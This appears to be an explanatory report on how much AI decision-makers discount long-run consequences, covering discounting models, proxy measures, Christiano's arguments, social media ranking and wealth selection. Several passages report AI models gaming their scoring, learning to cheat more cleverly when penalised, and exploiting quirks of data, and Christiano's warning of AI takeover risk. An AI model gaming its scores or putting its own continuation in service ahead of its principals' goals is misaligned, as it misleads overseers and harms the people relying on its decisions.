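# Whether AI agents discount long-run consequences, and how that shapes institutional outcomes

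## What it means to discount the future

Discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it comes. A household does it when it borrows, and a government does it when it weighs a clinic that could open next year against a flood barrier that will matter in the 2070s. Firms and governments have begun to hand such decisions to AI systems. This report is about how much weight those systems give to consequences that arrive years later, and what that means for the institutions that rely on them.

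Suppose a city puts an AI decision-maker in charge of its bridge budget, a job a human official used to do. This year the system can spend $200,000 sealing a bridge deck against water and road salt, which would spare the city a $1 million repair in fifty years. Or it can defer the work and spend the money on something residents will notice by the summer. These figures are invented, but the choice is an ordinary one. Deferring the work could be short-sighted or it could be sound budgeting, and the entry in the accounts would look the same either way.

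### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

The standard method is compound interest run backwards. An amount A that arrives in t years has a value today of

V = A / (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the value placed on an outcome falls as it recedes into the future. One million dollars due in 50 years is worth about $372,000 today at a rate of 2%, and about $34,000 at 7%. A bridge manager that discounts at 2% therefore seals the deck, and one that discounts at 7% defers. Because the rate compounds, five percentage points make an elevenfold difference over fifty years. The philosopher Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, traces the quarrel between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over how much climate action pays for itself almost entirely to this number. Stern used 1.4% and Nordhaus 5%.

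The discount factor expresses the discount rate as a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies value for each step of delay. A rate of 7% corresponds to a yearly factor of 1/1.07, or about 0.935. Economists usually write the factor as delta, while machine-learning researchers, who build one into the training of many AI systems, write it as gamma. A planning horizon, by contrast, is how far ahead a decision-maker considers consequences at all, whatever weight it gives them. A manager that never looks past year ten will ignore the fifty-year repair at any discount rate.

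Under exponential discounting, each extra year of delay cuts value by the same proportion. The ranking of two dated outcomes therefore stays the same as both draw nearer, and a plan that looked best last year still looks best today unless there is new information. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the model in 1937 and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*). People mostly don't discount at a constant rate. When Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want later in place of $15 now, the median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%.

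A hyperbolic formula fits such answers better:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here D is the delay and k sets how steeply value falls. Value falls quickly at first and then more slowly, which produces plan reversals. Frederick and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but also prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. The formula yields both preferences when k is 0.2 per day. Tomorrow's $110 is worth 110/1.2, or about $92, which is less than $100 now. When the payments are 30 and 31 days away, the $100 is worth 100/7, or about $14.30, and the $110 is worth 110/7.2, or about $15.30, so the person prefers to wait. With this k, the preference switches when the nearer payment is five days away. An exponential discounter never switches, because the comparison is always between $100 and $110 times one day's discount factor, however far away the payments are. A bridge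 manager who discounts hyperbolically could schedule the sealing for the year after next, defer it when that year arrived, and keep deferring it until the deck failed.

*Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) sets out a simpler version that economists often use. It discounts exponentially but also multiplies the value of every future payoff by beta, a number below 1. If beta is 0.8 and there is almost no other discounting, $110 tomorrow counts as $88, which is less than $100 now. If both payments are delayed by a month, they count as $88 and $80, so the larger payment is preferred. This extra weight on immediate rewards is called present bias.

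It is less clear how far the human pattern applies to decisions about bridges. When Frederick and colleagues plotted estimated discount rates from many studies, excluding studies with horizons of a year or less, the rates no longer declined as the horizon lengthened. Most of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting is therefore about short delays.

### Why discount at all

The best defence of a manager that defers is that money can earn a return. If the city can invest at 4% above inflation, $200,000 grows to about $1.42 million in fifty years, enough to pay for the $1 million repair with about $420,000 left over. Deferral then benefits the bridge's future users too, provided the city sets the money aside. Frank Ramsey argued in 1928, in a passage that Ericson and Laibson quote, that anyone who can borrow or lend at a given interest rate must discount money at that rate, whatever they think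 of future wellbeing. So a preference for money sooner is, by itself, weak evidence of caring little about the future.

Growth gives another reason. If people in fifty years are richer, an extra dollar will do less for them than it does for people now. The equation that bears Ramsey's name puts this together with impatience:

r = p + ηg

In this formula, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less useful as people grow richer, and p is the rate of pure time preference, the discount on wellbeing merely because it comes later. If g is 2%, η is 1 and p is zero, consumption per person rises about 2.7 times in fifty years, and an extra dollar then does 37% as much good as it does today. This gives the same $372,000 as before, but none of the discount comes from impatience. If future people turn out poorer, the growth term changes sign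 and their gains count for more than ours.

Another reason to discount a future benefit is that nobody may be there to receive it. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that a flood destroys the bridge or the city reroutes the road. The bridge then has about a 61% chance of still being in use after fifty years. Survival chances multiply year by year just as discount factors do, so a yearly risk of 1% adds roughly one percentage point to the discount rate. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's guidance for appraising public projects, uses a standard rate of 3.5%, made up of 1% for catastrophic and systemic risk, 2% for growth and 0.5% for pure time preference.

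Uncertainty about the right discount rate can make the effective rate fall as the horizon lengthens. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 2% or 7%. A benefit of $1 million in fifty years is then worth either $372,000 or $34,000 today. The average, about $203,000, corresponds to a single rate of 3.2%, which is below the 4.5% midpoint. Over two hundred years the equivalent rate falls to about 2.4%, because the 7% case adds almost nothing to the average. The economist Martin Weitzman used this argument to support discount rates that decline with distance. Greaves also reports Christian Gollier's objection that averaging what today's money would grow into, rather than what future money is worth now, makes the equivalent rate rise with distance towards the highest candidate. Neither way of averaging follows in general from maximising expected wellbeing, so the case for a declining rate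 is weaker than the arithmetic suggests.

Pure time preference is the disputed part. Many economists and philosophers, including Ramsey, have held that p should be zero because curing a headache does the same good whichever year it is. Greaves adds the example of Sarah, who could live in this century or the next. Suppose she would be slightly better off living later and nobody else would be affected. The later life seems plainly better, yet a positive p can rank it as worse. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, quotes the philosopher John Broome's remark that to many philosophers pure time preference "seems a reprehensible practice".

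Mogensen defends pure time preference by arguing that just as people may give extra weight to their own family, a generation may favor those nearer to it in time. Beard and Kaczmarek also argue, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, that moral concern for future wellbeing should fall with time, partly because of special duties and overlapping moral concern. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a zero rate of pure time preference (p) demands too much. Under some plausible-looking assumptions, it would require the present generation to save more than two thirds of its income for people who will probably be richer anyway. One reply is that Arrow's result depends on η, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its usefulness, so a higher η would remove the excessive saving and leave p at zero.

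The practical stakes are modest for most public works. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommended keeping p at 0.5%, while the research centre CETEx wants zero and calls anything higher "difficult to justify morally". Half a percentage point takes about 22% off the value of a benefit fifty years away and 78% off one three hundred years away, so the dispute matters far more for nuclear waste than for a bridge deck. Residents can also make the partiality argument for themselves, but an AI manager has no generation of its own to favour and could invoke the argument only on behalf of its principal, the person or body it acts for.

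### Three causes of short-sighted behaviour

Now suppose that none of these defences applies and sealing the deck is clearly worth the money, but the manager still defers it. The manager may give the distant repair little weight. It may have poor foresight and expect the deck to last. Or it may have a short evaluation window, the period over which the city scores its results. If the city judges the manager on three years of spending, a cost in year fifty does not affect its score. The manager could forecast the damage exactly and still score best by deferring.

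Poor foresight is the easiest of these to mistake for impatience, and Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, worked out why. They model a decision-maker with no time preference at all, for whom a benefit in year fifty counts exactly as much as the same benefit today. It cannot observe the true size of the benefit. It has a prior expectation from experience of similar events, with an average of μ, and it simulates the event, which yields a signal equal to the true value plus random noise. The noise averages zero, so the simulations are not biased in either direction, but its variance grows in proportion to the distance t. The best estimate then lies between the prior average and the signal:

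estimate = μ + D(t) × (signal − μ), with D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

Here D(t) is the weight on the signal, and α is the noise variance added by each period of distance, divided by the variance of the prior. Signals about more distant events are noisier, so they get less weight. When the prior mean is near zero, the average estimate is the true value times 1/(1 + αt), which is the hyperbolic formula with α in place of k. An observer who saw only the choices would measure a discount function even though the decision-maker has none. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting.

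In their example, a driver sees a pothole ahead. Swerving costs 2 and hitting the pothole will cost 4. Most potholes the driver has met cost about 1, and the view from this distance is so poor that the driver gives it a weight of only one tenth. The driver's estimate averages 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3, which is less than the cost of swerving, so the driver stays on course and takes the damage of 4. A bridge manager whose records consist mostly of decks that aged well would underestimate the cost of a $1 million repair in the same way. If past decks failed badly and the true cost is small, distance instead inflates the estimate, and the manager spends too much on a sound bridge.

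Some evidence fits this account well. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys doing an abstract on-screen task behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second, while the same monkeys showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing. In another experiment, people who had an hour to think before dividing a chore between now and later chose more patiently, though the hour may also have reduced temptation.

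Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, tested whether people produce the hyperbolic curve even when no delay is involved. They asked people to value, for example, $50 paid in 12 months, and also $50 paid immediately but reduced by 4% 12 times in a row. The second question has a correct answer, about $30.60, which doesn't depend on patience. People still produced the hyperbolic curve, discounting too much for a few reductions and too little for many. The researchers attribute about 85% of the declining impatience in their data to valuation errors. Participants had every relevant fact, so these are errors of calculation rather than forecasting, but they too look like a time preference. With real delays, people chose more patiently when both payments were moved into the future by the same amount. This effect did not appear in the task without delays, so it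 is better evidence of true present bias than the shape of the curve.

To find out which cause explains the bridge manager's choice, the city can first compare the manager's forecast of the deck's condition with what happened to similar bridges. If the forecast is too optimistic, the city gives the manager the engineers' figures and lets it choose again. If the manager then chooses to seal the deck, that suggests poor foresight was the cause. If it defers despite having accurate figures, the city can lengthen the evaluation window and score it on projected fifty-year costs. If it then seals the deck, the scoring was responsible. If it still defers, it gives the future little weight. The scoring test is harder to interpret when the manager is an AI, because the window that shaped its behaviour may have been set in training, and new instructions do not necessarily undo the effects of training.

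A request to have one's future choices restricted is better evidence of present bias than a reversed plan, because poor foresight also produces reversals. Someone who knows about their own present bias may want the repair money locked away where they cannot divert it. The decision-makers in Gabaix and Laibson's model never pay to limit their own choices, because they lack information, not self-control. The absence of such a request does not rule out present bias, since a person who has it but does not expect to give in to it will not ask for a lock either.

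A single measured discount rate is also limited evidence of how someone values the future, because the rate can vary with the amount of money involved. Thaler's respondents treated $15 now as equal to $60 in a year, and $3,000 now as equal to $4,000 in a year, which Frederick and colleagues convert to rates of 139% and 29%. Researchers who measure discount rates in AI models have to account for the same variation.

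The "time horizon" that evaluators report for AI models is another distinct quantity, and it measures ability. This task-length horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. A model with a horizon of one working day can finish about half of the programming tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day, though the model itself may need only minutes. A model with a very long task-length horizon could still defer every bridge repair, and a much weaker one could always choose $110 next year over $100 now. Greater ability may well improve a model's forecasts and so reduce its as-if discounting, but it doesn't determine how much weight the model gives the future or over what period anyone scores its results.

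## The view that AI decision-makers will favour the short run

The view that AI decision-makers will favour the short run starts from how they are scored. An AI system that manages bridges will defer a repair if the city scores it on three years of spending, even if it has perfect foresight and no impatience. Developers train an AI system by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting it towards whatever scored well. Firms and governments then keep or replace the system according to results they can see. Training and selection both need a score that arrives in time to be useful, and nobody can wait fifty years to find out whether this year's maintenance plan was good.

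When people can't score an outcome soon enough, they can use a proxy measure, which is a quantity they can score sooner. The number of complaints this year might stand in for the condition of the city's bridges in fifty years. This works as long as whatever reduces complaints also preserves the bridges. But repainting the railings can reduce complaints without preserving the bridges, and a system that searches hard for a better score is likely to find that option. The decay appears decades later, when the decisions of several managers or a run of hard winters could also explain it.

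All of this can happen even if the system does not discount the future heavily. Research on reward-seeking addresses the separate question of whether training on quick scores also gives a model a lasting tendency to pursue them.

### Christiano's argument

The main statement of this view is the first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), under the heading "You get what you measure". Christiano is an AI safety researcher who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In his example, someone who wants a voter named Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because the helper can't quickly see whether the help was any good and has to understand why one choice would turn out better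 than another. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their effective control over resources.

Institutions already favour goals that are easier to measure. Christiano argues that machine learning will strengthen this tendency, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies for any goal where progress can be measured quickly, but helps much less with other goals. He expects companies that pursue profit this way to end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. He also expects police forces that try to raise the public's reported sense of security to end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints.

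For a while, he says, people will notice these problems and repair the proxies. His argument depends heavily on the claim that the repairs eventually fail. As the world grows more complex, repairing the proxies becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people also hand that job to systems that learn by trial and error, which need a measurable goal of their own. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer. Later work on gradual disempowerment develops a similar picture.

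The essay extrapolates from a trend and reports no experiments, and its claim that repairs will fail is the easiest part to doubt. In a comment on it, Carl Shulman objected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse things like Facebook's maximisation of clicks. Christiano conceded in the same discussion that the period he describes could look brief to an onlooker, because he expected very rapid technological change soon afterwards. If that period lasted only a year or two, many of the five-year and fifty-year losses that concern institutions would not have time to appear.

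Christiano has recently warned of a more sudden danger. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he described "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He argues that training produces models that aim for high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A takeover would probably require a lot of planning ahead, so the lectures support the short-run view mainly through their account of what training rewards.

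The worry about repairs remains. Paul Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says he thinks better grading will help for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

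### A policy that wins for 90 days

Suppose a company has 100,000 subscribers, each bringing in $10 of profit a month, and 1% of them leave every month. The company puts an AI decision-maker in charge of customer service and scores it on profit over 90 days. The system can cut the service, which raises monthly profit to $12 per subscriber. Few customers need help in any given month, so the share leaving each month stays at 1% for three months, then rises to 3%.

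| | Keep the service | Cut the service |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, first 3 months | $2.97 million | $3.56 million |
| Profit, first 2 years | $21.4 million | $21.5 million |
| Profit, 5 years | $45.3 million | $34.9 million |
| Subscribers in month 60 | 55,300 | 17,300 |

The cut raises profit by 20% over 90 days but lowers it by 23% over five years. With future profit discounted at 7% a year, the five-year total is still about a fifth lower. Cumulative profit stays higher with the cut for two full years. By then a rival may have launched or the company may have raised its prices, so a manager would have several plausible explanations for the falling subscriber count.

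A more powerful search for high-scoring policies makes the final result worse only under certain conditions. Suppose each policy's 90-day gain has a sound part, which has no later cost, and a borrowed part, which has one. The two parts vary independently across policies, and each is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million. The best score then averages about $2.2 million among 10 policies and about $4.6 million among 1,000. On average, half of the winning score is borrowed, so the wider search roughly doubles the gap between the score and the sound gain, from $1.1 million to $2.3 million.

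If each borrowed dollar costs one dollar later, the company comes out $2.3 million ahead with the wider search and $1.1 million ahead with the narrow one. If each costs three dollars, it ends up $2.3 million behind with the wider search and $1.1 million behind with the narrow one. The break-even cost is two dollars. Outcomes can therefore keep improving while the gap between proxy and outcome grows, and the pessimistic conclusion holds only if borrowed gains are expensive. In the customer-service example, later losses were more than $18 for each dollar gained in the first 90 days.

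Anthropic found a gap of this kind when it set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a research problem, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The problem was how to get a weak AI model to teach a stronger one, scored from 0, for no improvement on the weak teacher, to 1, for the stronger model's full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude agents reached 0.97 in five more days. When Anthropic applied the best method to one of its production models, the improvement was not statistically significant. Anthropic noted that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with, though it had tried only one simple way of evaluating the method in production. The method failed to carry over from one setting to another without any long delay, so this case supports the claim about search better than the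 claim about time.

Developers are making progress in reducing outright cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the security start-up Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its scoring 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time. Models from several other developers had rates above 10%. But the system that cut customer service earned its 90-day profit honestly, and a perfectly honest system with the same instructions could make the same choice.

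### Evidence from social media feeds

For many years, social media companies have let automated systems choose what people see, so their feeds are one of the longest-running tests of the argument. Twitter's ranking system predicted whether a user would reply to a post, share it or spend at least two minutes on it, and used these predictions to order the feed. Such engagement is a proxy for whether people value what they see.

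Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared that proxy with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten posts the ranking system would have shown each user, plus the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then rated the posts in random order. The posts the system picked expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the most recent posts, and the political ones expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other side.

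Users said they wanted the political posts the system chose less than the most recent political posts, by 0.18 standard deviations. Across all posts, they preferred the system's choices by 0.06 standard deviations. Twitter's experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The proxy therefore diverged modestly from what users said they wanted in political posts and tracked it weakly overall, which is a milder result than the argument's supporters might expect.

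The study also compares two short-run measures, because users gave their ratings during the survey. Milli and colleagues say that they did not capture long-term effects. They suggest that the effects could grow if people learn to write the kind of post the system rewards. They also cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant change in political hostility between two weeks and three months after researchers altered people's feeds. Those experiments could not capture changes in what everyone else posted.

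When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by users' stated preferences instead of the proxy, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because users saw fewer posts from the other political side. A company that adopted this measure still wouldn't know the effects, over five years, of lowering anger or of showing users fewer opposing posts.

### Whether owners would correct the measure

One objection to this view is that owners want long-run profit. A company that loses $10 million over five years because of a badly chosen 90-day score has a strong reason to find out why and change the score. Google's work on search advertising is the best evidence that companies can do this.

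Google normally judged changes with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. In a short test, more ads bring in more money. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) tested whether people who saw more or worse ads gradually learned to ignore them. After treating the groups differently for several months, they showed both groups identical ads, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen earlier. Comparing revenue for longer would not have answered the question, because the immediate effect of the extra ads changes with the seasons and with other updates, and can hide the slower change in habits.

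The researchers added a second design to watch the change as it happened. Each day they gave the new version to a freshly drawn set of users and compared them with people who had been seeing it for weeks. Both groups saw the same thing that day, so only their past exposure differed. People's willingness to click drifted towards a new level and settled there. Seeing good ads made people more willing to click, and seeing poor ads made them less willing. A blog post about the research, also called *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), explains that a company showing more ads has to use more of the lower-quality ones in its stock, so average quality falls.

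Google then built these findings into the automated system by changing the auction that decides which ads appear. From 2011 the ranking took long-term effects into account, and over two years Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50%. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), by Hohnhold and colleagues, reports the same cut and says it was good for users and for the business, but gives no revenue figure. For the internet at large, the paper claims only that fewer ads could have a "neutral, or even positive" effect on business in the long term. Even on the cautious reading, Google found that its short-run measure was misleading and replaced it with a better one, as the objection predicts.

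Defenders of the view can reply that Google had unusually favourable conditions. Its studies of long-term effects typically exposed users to a change for only about three months, roughly the period covered by the 90-day score in the subscription example. That was long enough because users' habits happened to settle quickly. Google could also randomise large numbers of people and repeat the experiment with different changes, yet it had so few completed studies that the researchers describe their data as "extremely small". They also found changes to the look of the page much harder to model. A city choosing a policy for its bridges can't first try two policies for fifty years, let alone repeat the trial.

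Measuring long-run effects also doesn't guarantee that a company will act on them. In 2015, the year the research appeared, Google tested showing four ads at the top of its search results instead of the usual three. According to The Star's *Google search upgrades make it harder for websites to win traffic* (2020), some employees warned that this could lower the quality of results, and one person familiar with the discussions said that the company went ahead because of pressure to meet Wall Street's growth expectations.

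In a similar case in February 2019, Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive at Google, declared an internal emergency because search revenue was likely to end the quarter "significantly behind" (Dischler, 2019, *Search revenue code yellow*). The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023) reports that engineers from the search and browser teams spent seven weeks investigating why people were making fewer searches than expected. MediaPost's *Emails Show Google Ads, Search, Chrome Execs Plotting To Boost Revenue* describes how executives discussed releasing a new mobile layout sooner, because a change in mid-to-late May would bring half a quarter's benefit or less. Ben Gomes, then head of search, worried that his team was "getting too close to the money", according to Gizmodo's *New Google trial docs explain why search is worse*.

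These emails came out at an antitrust trial, where Gomes also testified in Google's defence about improvements to search. They show that senior people at Google planned around the end of a quarter even though the company had excellent long-run data, but they don't establish that it abandoned its long-run ad measures or that the changes cost it money later.

Correction also requires an owner who bears the later loss. When Google's users learn to ignore ads, Google loses the clicks. If a feed makes politics more hostile, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the platform, and even an owner with perfect measurements would have little financial reason to fix it. An owner can also avoid the later loss by selling. An investor who sells the subscription company after two years leaves with slightly more profit than if the company had kept its customer service, but the company then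 has about 52,000 subscribers when it could have had 79,000. The seller bears that loss only if the buyer traces the decline to its cause and pays less.

The newsletter Silicon Continent argues that public bodies have a harder time still, because they have no equivalent of profit and aims such as public safety are hard to measure. The political scientist Laurel Eckhouse studied what happens when police departments manage by crime statistics. In her model, such monitoring can draw even public-spirited officials into work that doesn't serve the public. Departments can also alter the figures by reclassifying a reported rape as "unfounded", which records that the crime did not occur. They can't do this with other violent crimes, so Eckhouse uses the difference to look for manipulation. A city that scored an AI system on reported crime would be training it on numbers that the police can change.

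## The view that AI decision-makers will be more patient than people

This view holds that AI decision-makers will be more patient than the people they replace, and that the patient ones will gradually gain control of a larger share of the world's resources. An AI system that manages a city's bridges, for example, has no bodily needs and will never retire or run for re-election. If nobody scores it on short-run results, it has few of a human manager's reasons to rush.

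Several writers have made parts of this case, most of them with something other than today's chatbots in mind. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long Views Are Coming* (Overcoming Bias), expects competition to favour organisations that can plan over long periods, and perhaps human minds copied into computers. Christiano applies the argument directly to AI in *Machine intelligence and capital*. He thinks there is a good chance that most resources will end up serving "extremely patient values", though he calls this "very far from certain". The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel focus on the people who own AI in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They expect that after full automation, and without heavy redistribution, nearly everything will belong to those wealthy owners who save most and invest for the long run.

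### Why an AI system might be patient

Death limits how long anyone can pursue a plan, and heirs often want something else, but operators can keep an AI running indefinitely and copy it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes an AI that enforces a constitution. Its operators store copies of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places, so they can reload the original and check whether later versions still follow its goals. This is as if a court could ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant in the US Constitution.

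But a long life doesn't give a system a reason to care about the future. Hanson concedes that "even immortals can prioritize the short run". A system that will still be running in fifty years has no reason to seal the bridge deck unless it has a goal that depends on the bridge's condition then.

AI systems' lack of a re-election or bonus date is a weaker reason to expect patience, because developers and employers usually set a deadline for results. The lack of a body may matter more, because hunger and tiredness can make people give in to temptation. But language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up human impatience anyway, which researchers can measure.

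Easier forecasting should reduce as-if discounting, which comes from poor foresight. In Gabaix and Laibson's formula, a forecast for year fifty gets a weight of 17% if α, which measures how fast forecasts get noisier, is 0.1. If an AI system's forecasts get noisier at a tenth of that rate, the weight rises to 67%. Gabaix and Laibson also note that people discount more when they are under too much mental load to think carefully, a problem that extra computing power could ease. But averaging a thousand runs of a forecast removes only errors that differ between runs, so if every run underestimates how fast salt corrodes steel, the average will too.

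### How patient savers come to own more

Suppose two parties can both invest at an interest rate r. Each has logarithmic utility, which means that a 1% rise in consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich the party is. An extra dollar is then worth 1/c to a party that consumes c. A party with discount rate p can give up a dollar this year and have 1 + r dollars next year. It saves up to the point where the two are worth the same:

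1/c₀ = (1 + r) / ((1 + p) × c₁)

Here c₀ and c₁ are consumption this year and next. Rearranging gives c₁/c₀ = (1 + r)/(1 + p), so consumption grows at roughly r − p a year. This is Ramsey's equation again, with η equal to 1.

Wealth grows at the same rate. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, show that a trader with logarithmic utility consumes a fixed fraction of its wealth each period, equal to one minus its discount factor, and reinvests the rest. With $1 million each, a party that discounts at 1% consumes about $9,900 in the first year and one that discounts at 3% consumes about $29,100. If both earn 4%, their wealth develops as follows:

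| | Wealth at a 1% discount rate | Wealth at a 3% discount rate | Patient party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| After 35 years | $2.8 million | $1.4 million | 67% |
| After 100 years | $18.7 million | $2.6 million | 88% |
| After 200 years | $349 million | $6.9 million | 98% |

The interest rate cancels out of the comparison, so the patient party's wealth relative to the other party's doubles about every 35 years, whatever rate they both earn. A patient party that starts with 1% of the total takes about 234 years to reach half.

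In the table, the impatient party still gets richer because the 4% interest rate is higher than its discount rate. It does worse if saving drives the interest rate down. As patient parties build up capital, each extra machine or building adds less output, and the return falls towards the patient parties' discount rate. At an interest rate of 1%, a party that discounts at 3% runs its wealth down by about 2% a year. Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that only the most patient would hold wealth in the long run, and Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved it for households that take the interest rate as given. Hayashi notes that if the interest rate stays constant, households split into those whose wealth grows without limit and those whose wealth shrinks to nothing or to subsistence. Becker's assumption is less realistic near the end of the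 process, because a household that owns nearly all the capital would notice its own effect on the interest rate.

Patient families have not taken over the world, and Christiano calls the simple model "empirically untenable" for the past. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of the world's output, because most output goes to workers as wages. Governments tax fortunes, and owners die and leave their wealth to managers or heirs with different values. Christiano argues that machine intelligence could weaken all of these checks. If machines do the work, an owner of 1% of the machines also collects 1% of what used to be wages. Owners could design managers that share their values exactly, and if the machines gained political representation, they could resist redistribution.

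### What the market has to be like

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the argument to a world with uncertainty, where a party can lose its wealth through bad bets as well as by spending it. In the standard version of their model, traders live forever, total resources stay within fixed bounds, and markets are complete, which means that people can buy a claim on any future event. Each trader then has a survival index:

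survival index = log(discount factor) − forecast error

A trader's forecast error is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the log of each event's true probability divided by the probability the trader assigns to it. The error is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct. Consumption tends to zero for any trader whose index is below the highest one. Risk appetite does not affect who survives.

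Accurate beliefs can therefore make up for impatience. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening each year, and a patient trader with a discount rate of 1% believes the chance is 60%. That trader's index is −0.0304. An impatient trader with a discount rate of 3% and correct beliefs has a higher index, −0.0296, and so ends up with everything in the long run.

When people cannot buy claims on every event, even patient traders with accurate beliefs may lose out. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe a case in which over-optimistic traders bid up asset prices. Well-informed traders respond sensibly by consuming more now and saving less, which eventually drives them out of the market.

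New arrivals and government policy can also weaken the result. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, model an economy that new people keep entering without any wealth. In the long run, the most patient people may own all the capital, or less patient people may own some too. Public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

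### Can an AI system benefit if it owns nothing?

An AI system that manages bridges does not own them or keep the profits. Trammell and Patel treat AI entrepreneurs as "pieces of capital, owned and passed down", and in a summary of their essay, Patel expects control to pass to descendants of the "most patient and sophisticated" of today's AI investors. If he is right, the process selects for patient owners. An impatient owner could still tell a very patient AI to pay out the profits every quarter.

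In *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), Assadi says he would let some future AI systems earn wages and own assets, but only those whose desires persist from one context to another. He says this makes no sense for current models. The selection argument therefore doesn't apply to today's models as owners, but it can apply to the funds and firms they manage, provided the owners let these reinvest. Hanson suggests creating such organisations, releasing them from tight human control and letting the ones that grow their assets best survive.

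### Replacement as a reason for haste

Developers now release new models every few months, so an AI model may serve for less time than most mayors. Suppose a model stays in service for one year on average and faces a constant risk of being replaced. It then has a 37% chance of still being in service a year from now. If it cares only about what happens while it is in service, it would behave very impatiently even with no time preference, because that chance works like a discount factor of 0.37, equivalent to a yearly discount rate of 172%.

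Replacement matters much less if the model and its successor both care about the bridge. If the model is replaced every year and each replacement has a 5% chance of having different goals, the model should discount by about 5% a year, because the resources it leaves behind may go to other ends. It would be as patient as a person who discounts at 3% if each successor had about a 97% chance of keeping its goals, or about 98.5% if replacement came twice a year. *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* applies the same reasoning to donors, who should discount for the chance that catastrophe, expropriation or a change of values makes their money worthless to them.

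Christiano allows for this objection, since he expects the same manager, or copies of it, to persist only "once technology is sufficiently stable", and it is still far from stable. A stored copy of the old model helps only if someone has a reason to consult it, and a city that replaced its bridge manager because the new one was better would probably follow the new one's advice.

Assadi argues that replacement might instead encourage saving. An AI system that expects to become obsolete, and has secure property, would want savings to support itself afterwards. He thinks such systems would also respect human property, because a rule that allowed robbing those who are no longer useful would soon apply to them. But this would require AI systems to have property rights, which none has, and a wish to enjoy wealth after they stop working, which developers have little reason to build in. For current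 models, replacement remains the strongest objection to the view that AI decision-makers will be more patient than people.

### Competition and the motives it rewards

A patient firm must also survive long enough to benefit from its patience. The example of the two savers assumed that both earn the same return. If the patient party earns 4% and discounts at 1%, its wealth grows at about 3% a year. An impatient rival that earns 7% and discounts at 3% grows at about 4%, so the rival's share of wealth rises. With these discount rates, two percentage points of extra return are enough to cancel the patient party's advantage. Trammell and Patel point out that small new firms often grow very fast by taking customers from established ones, and that private investors can get returns that ordinary savers cannot.

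Hanson accepts that competition has so far produced mostly short-run behaviour. He writes that even machine-learning systems selected for winning at the end of a game tend to do it by reacting to their immediate situation. He expects longer-term planning to prevail eventually because it is useful and the only obstacle is that it is hard to do. He could still be right over centuries, but that is little help to a company that cut-price rivals could bankrupt within two years.

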